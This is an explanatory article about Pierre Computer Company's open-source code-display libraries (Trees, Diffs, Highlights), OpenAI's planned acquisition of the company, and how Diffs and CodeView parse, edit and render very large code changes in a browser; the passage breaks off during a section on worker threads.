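# Trees, Diffs and Highlights: Pierre's open-source code tools and their purchase by OpenAI

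## Code review in a browser and the company behind the tools

Trees, Diffs and Highlights are open-source software libraries for showing code in a web browser. Trees draws the list of files and folders in a project, Diffs shows what changed between two versions of a file, and Highlights colours code so that a keyword looks different from a comment. The Pierre Computer Company of San Francisco makes all three. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre. It already used Trees and Diffs in the app for Codex, its coding agent (an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps). The deal needed regulatory approval, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) reported that the two firms would stay separate until it closed.

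The libraries support code review, in which someone reads a change before it goes into a product. Reviewers now read code generated by agents as well as code written by colleagues. Amadeus DeMarzi, an engineer who works on Diffs, said on the web development podcast Syntax that an agent can easily come back with 10,000 lines of changes (*Diffs, Trees, and VS Code 2.0*, 2026). DeMarzi added that nobody will review all of them but that an app may still have to show them.

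### One changed line

To review a change, people need to know how the files looked before it. Git, the standard open-source program for recording the history of files, keeps earlier versions. When programmers finish a piece of work, they commit it, and Git stores a snapshot of the files with the author's name, the date and a short message. The files and their snapshots make up a repository.

Suppose a repository holds a four-line file, `price.js`, whose job is to add 25% tax to a price of 20. The third line has a bug: it adds the tax rate itself to the price, so the program prints 20.25. A programmer corrects the formula and the program prints 25. Git can then print the difference between the two versions:

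```
--- a/price.js
+++ b/price.js
@@ -1,4 +1,4 @@
 const price = 20;
 const rate = 0.25;
-const total = price + rate;
+const total = price * (1 + rate);
 console.log(total);
```

This text is a patch, which lists the changed lines with a few unchanged lines around them. The top two lines name the old and new files. Below them, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one. The unmarked lines help a reader, or a program applying the patch to another copy of the file, find the right place. The line with the at-signs opens a hunk, which is one continuous changed region with its surrounding lines. Its numbers mean that the region starts at line 1 and runs for four lines in both the old and new files. If a longer file also had a change 200 lines further down, the patch would contain a second hunk and leave out nearly everything in between.

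A diff shows the differences between two versions of a file. The raw patch is a crude diff. A more readable one numbers the lines, tints the old line red and the new line green, and highlights the characters that changed within the line. It may stack the old line above the new one or put the two versions side by side. Many teams read diffs on GitHub, Microsoft's site for hosting code. There a programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the shared copy of the project, and colleagues comment on the diff.

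### Libraries and packages

A library is code that developers can reuse in their own programs. Developers mostly share libraries in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, as packages through npm, a public registry. Running `npm install @pierre/diffs` downloads the Diffs package, and the developer's app can then call its functions. Packages usually depend on other packages. DepScope, a site that tracks packages, lists seven that Diffs needs, including Shiki, the open-source highlighter that colours its code by default.

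A file list can be worth borrowing because it involves more than it seems to. *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions that Trees can add search to a sidebar, let people drag folders to new places, and flag recently added or updated files. These features have to keep working as a project grows to tens of thousands of files.

Few companies will pay for that much care over a sidebar. Alex Sexton, the Pierre engineer who worked on Trees, told Syntax that in ten years at the payments company Stripe, nobody ever spent three months on one. Sexton did at Pierre, which put a full-time designer and a senior engineer on a single library for months at a time. App makers can install the result for free, but their apps then depend on someone else's code and on its maintainers continuing to fix it.

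### Why code slows a page down

Before painting a page, a browser turns the text it receives into the DOM, an in-memory tree of everything on the page, and works out the size, position and colour of each item. A bigger tree takes longer to process and uses more memory.

Syntax highlighting, which colours code by the role of each word or symbol, makes the tree for a page of code very big. The highlighter splits each line into tokens, and the page typically wraps every coloured token in its own element. The corrected line in `price.js` has eleven tokens, counting the brackets and the semicolon. A file with 10,000 such lines would need up to 110,000 elements, before any line numbers or buttons. In a single colour, the same text could be held in one element per line, or in one element for the whole file.

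Splitting the text into tokens also takes time. DeMarzi estimated that even a fast highlighter would need about 100 milliseconds for a 10,000-line file. Many screens refresh 60 times a second, which gives the browser about 17 milliseconds to prepare each frame, and a page's JavaScript normally runs on the same thread as much of the work of drawing the page. Highlighting such a file can therefore make the browser miss about six frames in a row, which the reader sees as a stutter.

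React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, can make this worse. It keeps its own copy of the page's structure, called the "virtual DOM", and compares each new copy with the last to find what it must update. That suits a page full of buttons and live data. DeMarzi objected that code usually doesn't change once it is on the screen, so the extra copy is mostly wasted work.

Wes Bos, one of the podcast's hosts, opened the episode by scrolling and resizing a page on GitHub, which lagged badly, and then moving quickly through Pierre's viewer without trouble. Bos admires the tools and demonstrated them on only one computer, so the demonstration doesn't establish how large the difference is.

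### From GitHub rival to storage and libraries

Jacob Thornton and Ian Ownbey founded Pierre in 2023 and joined that year's winter batch at Y Combinator, a startup accelerator. They had met as early engineers at Twitter, where Ownbey was the first intern. Thornton also co-created Bootstrap, a widely used open-source kit of ready-made parts for web pages. In 2016 the two started a mobile app, Bumpers. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase later bought it, and they led a product team there for five years.

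The founders first wanted to build a better way to review code. In their launch post on *Pierre*, Y Combinator's page about the company, they complained that pull requests on GitHub often lacked context, took too long to approve and shut out anyone who was not an engineer. Pierre would let a change's author rearrange its diff, break a large pull request into smaller pieces and put explanations next to the code. Designers and product managers could also comment in real time. The founders were looking for fast-growing teams of roughly 25 to 50 engineers to try it.

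By November 2023 the plan had grown, and Thornton was "building a new git platform", according to Arc's *A Convo w/ Jacob Thornton* (2023), meant to take an idea from conception to live preview in one package. Pierre was not open source at that point. *Pierre*, a page on the product-launch site Product Hunt, records a launch on 26 February 2024 as "The product engineering tool", with code hosting, review, documentation and automated testing in one place, and a second on 5 March 2025 as "Joyful code review". In an undated set of answers about its brand, Pierre Computer Company said it would charge per seat, with additional pricing for automated testing. It also complained that code diffs had not materially changed since the 1970s, when people read code on paper.

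This GitHub rival never really caught on, DeMarzi told Syntax. Sexton recalled that other firms admired the product and said they needed all of its parts, but could not move everyone onto it. Thornton had also found the existing open-source libraries for showing diffs dated, and DeMarzi described them as 2012 solutions to 2012 problems. So Pierre split its product, turning the underlying Git storage into a paid service and the interface into free libraries.

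Pierre's paid service is Code Storage. Pierre Computer Company's *INTRODUCING CODE.STORAGE* (14 October 2025) describes it as Git hosting that other companies build into their own products under their own names. A customer's app creates repositories and reads and writes files through an API, a set of commands that lets one program call another. Typical customers run AI products that generate code for their users and need somewhere to store it. Pierre Computer Company's *Git infrastructure at scale* lists Lovable, Bolt and Amp as customers, and Deutscher reports that Lovable cut the delay in retrieving code by about 70%. Sexton cited a recent peak of 15,000 new repositories a minute for three hours, or 2.7 million in total. Storing a gigabyte costs half a cent an hour if someone has accessed the repository in the past seven days and a fiftieth of a cent if nobody has, or about $3.65 and 15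 cents a month. Data transfer is extra. An app can use the Diffs and Trees libraries without a Code Storage account and keep its code anywhere.

The two halves of the business were commercially linked. Asked how Pierre made money from open-source projects, Sexton pointed to Vercel, which gives away the web framework Next.js and sells hosting to the people who use it. Sexton reasoned that a company that needs Git storage on the scale of AI products probably also has to display file trees and diffs, and may come to trust Pierre with the rest. On this account, Code Storage made the money, and the libraries were partly a way to find customers for it. The engineers also said that they liked building such things and sharing them.

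### Release dates

Pierre created its public code repository on 19 September 2025, according to *pierrecomputer/pierre*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of open-source projects. By 2 June 2026 the repository had 4,907 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

The diff library came first, under another name. Its early website, Pierre Computer Company's *Precision Diffs*, already offered stacked and side-by-side layouts, comments between the lines and a choice of colour themes. The library could also compare any two files, whether or not Git had a history for them. Pierre had AI-generated code in mind here, since a model that produces two versions of a file does not always leave an orderly history. New versions of the library appeared every few days. *@pierre/precision-diffs*, a page by the package-security firm Socket, shows 27 versions by 13 November 2025, the latest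 of them 0.4.8. The old package eventually stopped at 0.6.1, its 48th version, according to Ecosyste.ms' *@pierre/precision-diffs*.

DepScope dates the current package, `@pierre/diffs`, to 10 December 2025, but the library is several weeks older than its current name on npm. The web developer Stefan Judis came across the package in 2026, noted that it had "just hit v1" and wondered how anyone could still get the domain diffs.com.

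The release date of Trees is less certain. Sexton called it "almost a month old" in the Syntax episode of 27 May 2026, which suggests a release around the end of April, or somewhat earlier if the episode was recorded well before it came out. Preview versions were in use before the release, including in the Codex app. Sexton also said in the episode that the ability to edit code inside a diff was by far the most requested feature, but would not promise a date for it. Pierre had shipped it by early November, when Newsroom America listed the Edit mode of Diffs among the company's work.

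Highlights is the newest of the three. Pierre Computer Company's *Highlights, from Pierre* labels it a beta and reports speed tests from 5 October 2026 and a test of version 0.2.0 from 21 October. Pierre built it especially for Diffs, but Diffs uses Shiki unless a developer switches to Highlights. Pierre Computer Company's *Words, from Pierre* presents a fourth, more recent library, also in beta, which displays chatbot answers as they arrive. It works with Markdown, the lightly marked-up text that chatbots usually write in. Its benchmarks date from 16 November 2026, twelve days after OpenAI announced the purchase.

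## Diffs: how two versions of a file become a reviewable change

When an app gives Diffs some code, the library records which lines differ, generates HTML (the markup browsers turn into pages) from that record, and displays it. A reviewer can then comment on a line, accept or reject part of the change, or correct the code in the same view.

### Two files or a patch

The simplest input to Diffs is a pair of complete files, each a `FileContents` object with a name and some text. Diffs normally uses the extension in the name to choose its colouring rules. If the change creates or deletes the file, the app passes `null` for the missing version. According to Pierre's documentation, an empty file still exists, so the app has to pass an empty string for it instead. If the app passed `null`, a reviewer might see a new file where someone had only added text to an empty one.

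Diffs then finds the differences using jsdiff, an open-source JavaScript package, unless the developer chooses `@pierre/patches`, which runs as WebAssembly, a compact low-level code format that browsers run quickly. By default, Diffs keeps four unchanged lines around each change.

An app can also supply a patch. In that case Git has usually compared the files already, so Diffs only has to parse the text into structured data. GitHub can put several commits into one patch file, so the function `parsePatchFiles` returns a separate entry for each commit, with its message and changed files.

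Developers have more control over the comparison when they give Diffs two files than when they give it a ready-made patch. For example, Diffs can ignore spaces at the start and end of each line when it compares two files. That setting has no effect on a patch until someone edits the code and Diffs has to run the comparison again.

### The record of one change

Both routes lead to a `FileDiffMetadata` record for each changed file. It holds the file's name, the kind of change (an edit, a rename, a new file or a deletion), the lines of code and the hunks. Pierre uses a small patch to `file.ts` as an example. Its hunk, headed `@@ -1,3 +1,3 @@`, covers three lines that set the constants `x`, `y` and `z`. The first and last lines stay the same, with `x` at 1 and `z` at 4. Only the middle one differs:

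```
-const y = 2;
+const y = 3;
```

Diffs stores the code in two lists. `deletionLines` holds the three lines of the old version, in which `y` is 2, and `additionLines` holds the three lines of the new version, in which `y` is 3. The names are a little misleading, because both lists include the unchanged lines for `x` and `z`.

The hunk divides the change into blocks. A context block covers lines that are the same in both versions, and a change block covers lines that someone removed or added. The blocks themselves contain no code. They give a number of lines and the place in each list where those lines start, counting from 0 as JavaScript does. This patch has three blocks:

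| Block | Variable | Start in `deletionLines` | Start in `additionLines` | Rows in unified view | Rows side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | `x` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change | `y` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Context | `z` | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 4 | 3 |

The old `y` and the new `y` share a row in the side-by-side view but need separate rows in the unified view, which has only one column. A block that removes two lines and adds five takes seven rows in the unified view and five side by side, with three blank spaces on the left. Diffs keeps the row totals for both views in the record, along with the row where each hunk starts. CodeView, the part of the library for very large changes, needs such numbers to calculate a page's length before drawing all of it.

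When a change removes one line and adds one, the two clearly belong side by side. In longer blocks, Diffs matches similar lines, which can alter the patch's original blocks and line order. Developers who want to see the patch exactly as Git made it can turn the matching off with `disableLineMatching`.

Diffs also compares the text within changed lines. In the example, it highlights the 2 and the 3. It normally compares whole words, though a developer can choose single characters instead. It skips this step for lines longer than 1,000 characters.

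### From the record to the page

Pierre's main design decision was to have the lower layers of Diffs produce text. Pierre gives the reason in its documentation: "browsers are rather efficient at rendering raw HTML". A renderer goes through the blocks, looks up the lines and builds a tree that describes the HTML elements, with one branch per side if the reviewer wants a side-by-side view. It then writes out the tree as a string. (The documentation calls this tree an AST, for abstract syntax tree, but it describes the structure of the web page and not of the program under review.)

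The browser can then read a whole stretch of code at once, so JavaScript doesn't have to create thousands of elements and attach them to the page one by one. Developers can also use React components, but these wrap the same plain JavaScript classes, so React doesn't need to keep its own copy of every coloured token. DeMarzi's complaint about using React for code was that it kept those copies.

Another advantage of strings is that a server can make them, so the page arrives with the diff already drawn and coloured. The code in the browser only has to connect the buttons and other controls to the existing HTML. This only works if the server and the browser start from exactly the same inputs.

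Diffs puts the HTML into a shadow DOM, a separate tree of elements attached to an ordinary element on the page. The page's own style rules mostly don't apply inside it, so a site that makes all its tables blue can't turn a diff blue by accident. This also means developers can't restyle the diff in the usual way. They can set variables for fonts, sizes and colours, or inject their own rules through the `unsafeCSS` option, but Pierre doesn't promise that injected rules will keep working after even a small update.

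Inside the shadow DOM, a grid defined in CSS, the language for styling web pages, arranges the diff in rows and columns and keeps the line numbers level with their code. On its product page, Pierre credits the shadow DOM and grid together with "fewer DOM nodes and faster rendering" but gives no measurements. The shadow DOM isolates the styles but doesn't remove any elements, so any reduction in nodes would have to come mainly from the grid.

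Diffs displays the code as plain text immediately, runs the highlighter in the background, and adds the colours when they are ready.

### What a patch leaves out

The example patch shows three lines of `file.ts`, which may be the whole file. Git normally includes three unchanged lines on each side of a change, so a single unchanged line at the end suggests that the file stops there. But Git can also be set to include just one, in which case hundreds more lines could follow.

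For this reason, Diffs sets `isPartial` to true on every record from a patch. The record's two lists contain only the lines in the patch. If the change were at line 250, the hunk's header would show how many lines came before it, but not what they contained or how many came after. For hidden code of unknown length, Diffs has the message "More unchanged context may be available".

The missing code matters to reviewers. Whether `y` should be 3 may depend on a function further down the file that uses it. When the app has supplied two full files, the reviewer can click on a bar that reads "19 unmodified lines" and see them. Each click reveals up to 100 lines. With a patch, the developer has to write a function called `loadDiffFiles` first. It works as follows:

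1. The reviewer asks for hidden lines or starts to edit.
2. Diffs calls `loadDiffFiles` and passes it the partial record.
3. The function fetches the old and new versions of the file, usually from the app's server, and returns them.
4. Diffs replaces the hunks and the two lists in the record with complete ones and sets `isPartial` to false.

The reviewer can then expand any part of the file or edit it. The app must fetch the same versions of the file that Git used to make the patch. If a colleague has changed the file since then, the latest version on the server may no longer match the lines on the screen.

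Without `loadDiffFiles`, trying to expand or edit a partial diff causes an error. Developers can also accidentally undo the loading, because Diffs completes the existing record instead of creating a new one. An app that parses the patch again each time it redraws the page goes back to a partial record.

When a patch creates or deletes a file, it contains all of the file's lines, but Pierre still doesn't support editing the file from the patch. This could be a nuisance in apps for reviewing coding agents' work, since agents often create new files. To let people correct those files, an app should pass Diffs the full file, with `null` for the old version.

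### Comments on a line

Pierre calls anything that an app attaches to a line an annotation. It can be a comment, a warning from an automated test or a pair of buttons. A comment on the new value of `y` would look like this:

```
{
  side: 'additions',
  lineNumber: 2,
  metadata: { id: 'why-three' }
}
```

The side identifies which version of the file the comment belongs to. The old `y` is also on line 2, so the line number alone would be ambiguous. Line numbers start at 1, and a comment on line 0 applies to the whole file and appears above the code. The metadata is for the app's own use and here holds a name for the discussion.

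The line number refers to the line in the file, not the row on the screen. The new `y` is on the third row in the unified view and the second row in the side-by-side view, but the anchor is the same in both. A comment therefore stays with its line when the reviewer switches views or expands hidden code above it.

Diffs positions each comment in the code, while the app builds the comment box through a function called `renderAnnotation`, stores the discussion and decides who may reply. To start a comment, a reviewer can click a plus button beside a line or drag it over several lines, and Diffs passes the selected range to the app. Pierre demonstrates this on the product page with a thread about a function for login tokens. One person asks whether the code should check a user's role against a list of allowed values, and two replies follow.

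### Accepting and rejecting changes

The same mechanism can put "accept" and "reject" buttons next to a change. The package's readme lists this as "Add your own accept/reject changes UI". Developers have to add the buttons themselves, but Diffs supplies the function they call, `diffAcceptRejectHunk`.

Accepting the hunk in the example keeps `y = 3`, and rejecting it brings back `y = 2`. In both cases Diffs turns the change block into context, leaving three unmarked lines, and corrects the line numbers of any later hunks. A third choice, "both", keeps the old lines and puts the new ones after them. That may be useful if two people have each added an item to a list, but in this example it would break the program, because JavaScript doesn't allow two declarations of `const y` in the same scope.

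A hunk can contain several nearby changes, and a reviewer may want only some of them. The app can specify a single block by its position in the hunk. The block for `y` has position 1 because the context block for `x` has position 0. Pierre's *Tags*, a list of releases, dates this feature to version 1.1.3.

The function only returns a new record. It doesn't change the file on disk or make a commit in Git, so a reviewer's decision is lost unless the app saves it.

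### Merge conflicts

Programmers often work on separate branches, which are parallel lines of development in the same repository, and merge them later. Suppose one branch changes `y` to 3 and another changes it to 5. Git can't tell which is right, so it writes both into the file and leaves the decision to a person:

```
const x = 1;
<<<<<<< HEAD
const y = 3;
=======
const y = 5;
>>>>>>> other-branch
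const z = 4;
```

The first version is the current one and the second is incoming. The Diffs component `UnresolvedFile` displays such files. It reads the markers, shows the current lines as removed and the incoming lines as added, and offers buttons to keep either version or both. When the user clicks one, Diffs removes the markers and shows the updated file.

Pierre says this view works "without running text diffing". Git has already marked where each version starts and ends, so Diffs doesn't need to compare them. This is probably a drawback when the two versions are long and nearly identical. Diffs treats each section as a whole, so a line that appears in both would show up once as removed and once as added.

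Version 1.1.3 reworked the component's parser and let it collapse the unchanged code between conflicts. The view is still in beta, and edit mode doesn't work in it, so someone who decides that `y` should be 4 has to pick one of the two versions and make the correction elsewhere.

### Editing inside the diff

Edit mode is Pierre's answer to the request that Sexton called the most common. It lets a reviewer fix a mistake without leaving the diff. It is also in beta, and it comes as a separate part of the package that an app can download only when somebody wants to edit. An editing session has five steps:

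1. The app turns editing on. In React it sets a property called `edit`, and in plain JavaScript it creates an `Editor` object and connects it to a diff already on the page.
2. Diffs gets the file ready. For a partial record it calls `loadDiffFiles` and waits for the answer. It may also wait for a background thread that is still colouring the code, so as not to do the work twice.
3. The editor attaches to the rows on the screen, and the app can place the cursor.
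4. The reviewer types. Only the new version is editable. Diffs updates the comparison with the old version and reports each change to the app, which can use the reports to save a draft.
5. The session ends, and the app returns either "accept", to keep the edited version on the page, or "reject", to go back to the earlier one.

If the developer hasn't written a function to handle the last step, Diffs rejects the edit automatically and the reviewer's corrections disappear from the page. Closing the diff during an edit also ends the session, and the app then has one last chance to save the text.

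The third step can be slow. The editor relies on extra markup that records where each token is. If the app hasn't requested this markup in advance, Diffs has to recolour and redraw the whole file when editing starts. Pierre says this blocks the page for seconds on large files. Requesting the markup in advance avoids the wait but makes the DOM bigger for every reader, including those who never edit.

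The editor has features of a full code editor, such as multiple cursors, search and replace, and underlining for errors that another tool has found. It can also show other people's cursors, but the app has to supply their positions and keep everyone's text in sync. A developer can connect the editor to an AI model that suggests the next edit. Once the reviewer has stopped typing for 300 milliseconds, the editor sends the model the recent changes and an excerpt around the cursor. It shows the suggestion as faint text, which the reviewer can accept by pressing Tab. Pierre's demonstration uses Codestral, a code model from the French company Mistral.

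### When the lines under a comment move

Suppose `file.ts` has two comments, one on line 2 of the new version about why `y` is 3, and one on line 2 of the old version about why `y` was ever 2. The reviewer now inserts `const w = 0;` at the top of the file.

The new `y` moves down to line 3, and Diffs moves the comment on it to the same line. The comment on the old `y` stays at line 2 because nobody has edited the old version. A comment on the whole file would stay at line 0. The diff now has five rows in the unified view and four in the side-by-side view. If the reviewer undoes the insertion, the comment on the new `y` goes back to line 2.

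The app should not update the comments' positions itself during a session. In an older version of the documentation, Pierre called edit mode experimental and told developers to write the moved comments back into their app's data after an edit. Pierre now advises against this, because a new list of comments replaces the one Diffs is keeping and can send comments back to their old positions. An app written to the older instructions therefore needs some changes before it can safely use the newer edit mode.

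Deleted lines are harder to handle. Suppose the reviewer decides `y` isn't needed and deletes `const y = 3;`. The comment on the old `y` still has its line, which the diff shows as removed, but the comment on the new `y` has lost its line. If Diffs left that comment at line 2, it would sit next to `const z = 4;` and seem to be about the wrong variable.

Pierre's instructions on moving comments give no explicit rule for a comment whose line is deleted. Elsewhere the documentation mentions annotations "that survive an edit", which implies that some do not, so the comment probably disappears with its line. That would be reasonable for a spelling checker's note but worse for a colleague's objection, especially if the author of the code could remove it by deleting and retyping the line.

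Undoing the deletion or rejecting the edit restores the comment. A developer can also guard against losing it, because Diffs gives the app both the original and final lists of comments when a session ends. The app can compare them by the names in the metadata and keep any missing comment in a list of outdated discussions. If it accepts the edit and saves only the final list, it could lose the comment permanently.

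### What survives a reload

Diffs normally discards the undo history and cursor position when an editing session ends. Developers can keep them by naming the session with the `editStateKey` setting. The next session with the same name then continues where the last one stopped. Diffs keeps up to 100 inactive sessions for plain files and another 100 for diffs.

All of this is in the browser's memory, so reloading the page erases it. To protect a draft, the app has to save the text elsewhere, such as on its server or in the browser's permanent storage. The undo history is lost even then, because Pierre provides no way to save it.

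| Event | Edited text | Undo history | Cursor and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session ends, no `editStateKey` | Stays only if the app accepts it | Lost | Lost |
| Session ends, with `editStateKey` | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Page reloads | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Page reloads after the app saved a draft | Restored by the app | Lost | Restored if the app saved them |

A side effect of the behavior in the second row is that rejecting an edit changes what the page shows but doesn't clear the named session. A reviewer who rejects a bad correction and later clicks "edit" again may find the correction still there. To avoid this, the app has to clear the session itself.

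### What a line-by-line comparison misses

Like Git, Diffs compares files line by line. This works for any text in any language, but it can make a small change look big. Take a program that imports two functions from another file:

```
import { read, write } from './files';
```

A programmer adds a third function, `copy`. The line is now too long for the team's formatting tool, which splits it up:

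```
import {
  copy,
  read,
  write,
} from './files';
```

The diff shows one removed line and five added ones, although the only real change is the addition of `copy`. A syntax-tree comparison would parse both versions into trees that describe the parts of the program, here an import with a list of names. Line breaks don't affect these trees, so the comparison would find one new name.

Programmers have asked for this. In May 2026 a Pierre engineer posting as amadeus shared an article about CodeView on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A commenter called joosters had hoped to read more about how to decide what has changed, and gave the example of an import list that a formatter had wrapped onto new lines. Another, nerdypepper, called the display of huge diffs "ultimately a gimmick", doubted that anybody reads a diff of 500,000 lines, and asked code-hosting sites to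 offer syntax-tree diffs instead. The top comments include no reply from amadeus to either of them.

Pierre's documented settings solve part of this problem. Ignoring spaces at the start and end of lines hides changes that only indent the code differently, which was another of joosters' examples. It doesn't hide the change to the import above, where the line breaks have moved. It is also risky in Python, which uses indentation to mark which lines belong to a loop. Unindenting a line can move it out of a loop and change the program's result, but with this setting the diff would show no change.

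Pierre lists no setting for comparing syntax trees, and adding one would mean changing the record. A change block can hold only a run of removed lines and a run of added ones, so it can't show that two pieces of code differ only in layout. The comparison would also need a parser for each programming language and a fallback for unfinished or broken code, which reviewers see fairly often. For now, an app could run its own syntax-tree tool and attach the result to the diff as an annotation, such as a note above the five green lines saying that only `copy` is new.

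## CodeView and DiffsHub: showing very large changes

The reformatted import turned one new name into six rows. A formatter or coding agent can make such changes across thousands of files. To display changes this large, Pierre introduced CodeView, a part of Diffs, in May 2026. It puts any number of files and diffs into one scrolling area. In *On Rendering Diffs* (2026), amadeus, almost certainly the Amadeus DeMarzi of the Syntax interview, describes the goal as "You should be able to just render any diff." amadeus acknowledges that this is impossible if taken literally, because browsers and memory have limits.

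### Where ordinary review pages fail

Most review pages handle small and medium changes well. On larger ones, amadeus writes, they may show one file at a time, make the reader load each file separately, or become sluggish. The article doesn't say how many lines it takes, but the big code-hosting sites publish their limits:

| Site | Lines in one change | Files in one change | Lines in one file |
|---|---|---|---|
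| GitHub | 20,000 | 300 | 20,000 |
| GitLab | 50,000 | 1,000 | No separate limit listed |
| Bitbucket | 8,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

The first row comes from GitHub's *Repository limits*, in the edition for companies that host GitHub themselves. GitHub loads only 400 lines of a file automatically and leaves out whatever exceeds a limit. It raised the file limit to 1,000 on its newer review page, according to *Pull request files changed public preview experience September 11 updates* (2025). The second row shows the defaults in GitLab's *Diff limits administration*. Administrators can double the line limit and triple the file limit. GitLab also collapses the files once a change reaches a tenth of any limit, which by default means 5,000 lines or 100 files. The Bitbucket limits come from Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs*. A 10,000-line change from an agent, as in DeMarzi's example,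 would exceed Bitbucket's limit and be collapsed on GitLab.

Pages can slow down well before content becomes too large for them to show. GitHub's *The uphill climb of making diff lines performant* describes pull requests that range from one line to millions. According to sysdesign-wiki's 2026 summary of that post, giant pull requests have thousands of files and more than 10,000 lines. They could use over 1 GB of JavaScript memory and put more than 400,000 elements in the DOM, and the page could take 275 to over 700 milliseconds to respond to a click. GitHub then simplified the components that draw each line and adopted virtualization for the largest pull requests, whereas CodeView uses it for everything.

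### Drawing only the visible rows

A change with 500,000 rows, each 20 pixels tall, is 10 million pixels long, but a window 1,000 pixels tall shows only 50 rows at a time. Virtualization keeps those rows in the page, with a small margin above and below, and leaves out the rest. The simpler virtualizer that came before CodeView has a default margin of 1,000 pixels, or 50 rows, on each side, so the DOM holds 150 rows. If every row had eleven tokens, like the corrected line in `price.js`, the page would need 1,650 coloured elements instead of 5.5 million.

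Suppose the reader has scrolled down 6 million pixels. Dividing by the row height of 20 pixels gives the top visible row, number 300,000 if the count starts at 0. The page therefore needs rows 299,950 to 300,099. An empty block 5,999,000 pixels tall replaces the rows above them, and another of 3,998,000 pixels replaces the rows below, so the scrollbar has the right proportions. When the reader scrolls down another 1,000 pixels, the program removes 50 rows at the top, adds 50 at the bottom and resizes the two blocks.

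Bos asked on Syntax why browsers can't do this themselves. The CSS property `content-visibility` lets a browser skip drawing content outside the window. Sexton replied that the browser would still have to hold the entire DOM in memory. DeMarzi added that pages have a maximum height, which he put at about 16 million pixels in Chrome. At 24 pixels a line, that allows about 670,000 lines. DeMarzi said DiffsHub works around the limit, but neither the interview nor the article explains how.

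A Hacker News commenter who thought all this was unnecessary repeated a file from the Linux kernel 600 times, put each of the 1.1 million lines in its own element with a red or green background, and opened the page in Chrome. The page didn't freeze. This is a fair point about plain text, but the page had no comments, buttons, or syntax highlighting, and highlighting alone would have added about 12 million elements at eleven tokens a line. Pierre replied that CodeView supports these features in every browser, on diffs of more than 36 million lines.

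Virtualization breaks the browser's "find in page" command, which can't find text in rows that aren't on the page. In May, CodeView had no replacement. Pierre has since added a search panel that covers every file, including collapsed ones, and opens the hidden code around a match. On large changes it searches in the background, so the match count keeps rising until the search finishes.

### Why a diff is harder than a list

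The arithmetic above depends on every row being 20 pixels tall. That is true of a simple list, but a diff breaks the rule in several ways:

- A line of 300 characters takes three rows in a column 100 characters wide. If the reader narrows the window, it may take five.
- The app draws the comments, so Diffs can't know their height in advance. A comment box also grows while someone types in it.
- A click on a collapsed region can reveal 100 lines, which pushes everything below it down by 2,000 pixels.
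- Colours arrive after the text. They normally leave the height alone, but the browser has to redraw rows that the reader may already have scrolled past.

Switching between the side-by-side and unified views is worse still, because it can change the height of every diff at once.

### Estimating first and measuring later

CodeView could get exact heights by drawing everything, but that would defeat the purpose. Even a loop over 8 million lines takes too long, DeMarzi told Syntax. So CodeView starts with an estimate for each file, using the row totals and hunks that Diffs recorded when it parsed the change. For a diff in the side-by-side view, the simplified formula is:

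```
(lineHeight * diff.splitLineCount) + (diff.hunks.length * hunkSeparatorHeight)
```

A file with 1,200 rows of 20 pixels and eight hunk separators of 32 pixels has an estimated height of 24,256 pixels. Adding the estimates for all files gives the length of the page and shows which files are near the window.

CodeView then has to find the right lines inside those files. The older virtualizer could start counting at the first line each time, which was slow in a hunk with hundreds of thousands of lines. CodeView saves checkpoints that link lines to their positions, and searches them by repeatedly halving the list. If a 500,000-line file had a checkpoint every 1,000 lines, CodeView would find the nearest one in about nine steps and then count at most 1,000 lines.

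Once the lines are on the page, CodeView measures them and stores any difference from the estimate. The 300-character line is 60 pixels tall instead of the estimated 20, so everything after it should be 40 pixels further down. CodeView reuses this correction unless the layout changes.

If an app's CSS makes the lines taller, the app must also pass the new height to CodeView, or these estimates will be wrong and scrolling will become inaccurate. Pierre provides a test setting that logs wrong estimates in the browser's console, but it slows the page too much to leave on.

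### Keeping the reader's place

Corrections above the window would make the text jump. Browsers normally prevent this by adjusting the scroll position, a feature called scroll anchoring. It doesn't work well here because CodeView keeps replacing the elements that the browser might use as an anchor, so CodeView turns the feature off and adjusts the scroll position itself.

Before CodeView changes the page, it picks the first fully visible line as an anchor and records its distance from the top of the window, say 12 pixels. It then draws the new rows and measures them. If a long line above the anchor is 40 pixels taller than expected, the anchor is now 52 pixels from the top, so CodeView scrolls by 40 pixels to put it back. This normally happens before the reader sees the new frame.

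The same method works when someone switches views halfway through a change. CodeView throws away its stored heights, makes new estimates, draws the area around the anchor and corrects the position. Bos tried resizing and zooming the page while it was still coasting from a fast scroll, and the method still worked.

### Avoiding blank areas

Browsers usually scroll a page on a different thread from its JavaScript, so scrolling stays smooth even when the JavaScript is busy. But the reader can scroll faster than the JavaScript can draw new rows. With ordinary virtualization, the window then shows one of the empty blocks.

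amadeus considered two ways around this. A program can pin the visible rows to the window and update them before every frame, so that they only seem to scroll. Nothing can go blank, but the scrolling stutters whenever JavaScript is late, and Safari limits such updates to 60 a second even on faster screens. Or the program can replace the browser's scrolling altogether with a fake scrollbar. This also gets around the maximum page height, but developers have to recreate the feel of scrolling on every system and make it work for people who use assistive technology.

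CodeView combines real scrolling with pinning, a method Pierre calls the Inverse Sticky Technique. Web designers often use CSS's "sticky" positioning to keep a heading at the top of the window while the text moves under it. CodeView applies sticky positioning to the whole block of drawn rows, with negative distances. In the example, the block is 3,000 pixels tall and the window 1,000, so the distance is −2,000 pixels at both ends. The block scrolls normally while the window is inside it. If the reader scrolls past the last row, the block's bottom edge sticks to the bottom of the window until the new rows are ready, so the reader briefly sees old code instead of a blank space.

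Another Hacker News commenter found content that "refuses to scroll" more disruptive than a brief blank. The author answered that this normally happens only on very large jumps, when readers don't know what they should be seeing anyway. That is convincing for a click far down the scrollbar, but less so for a slow phone, where ordinary scrolling might also be too fast for the program.

### Colouring code on worker threads

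A web worker is a background thread that runs JavaScript. It can't access the page directly and can only exchange messages with it. Diffs uses a small pool of workers to colour the code while the page shows it as plain text. Each worker runs its own copy of the highlighter and sends back the coloured code.

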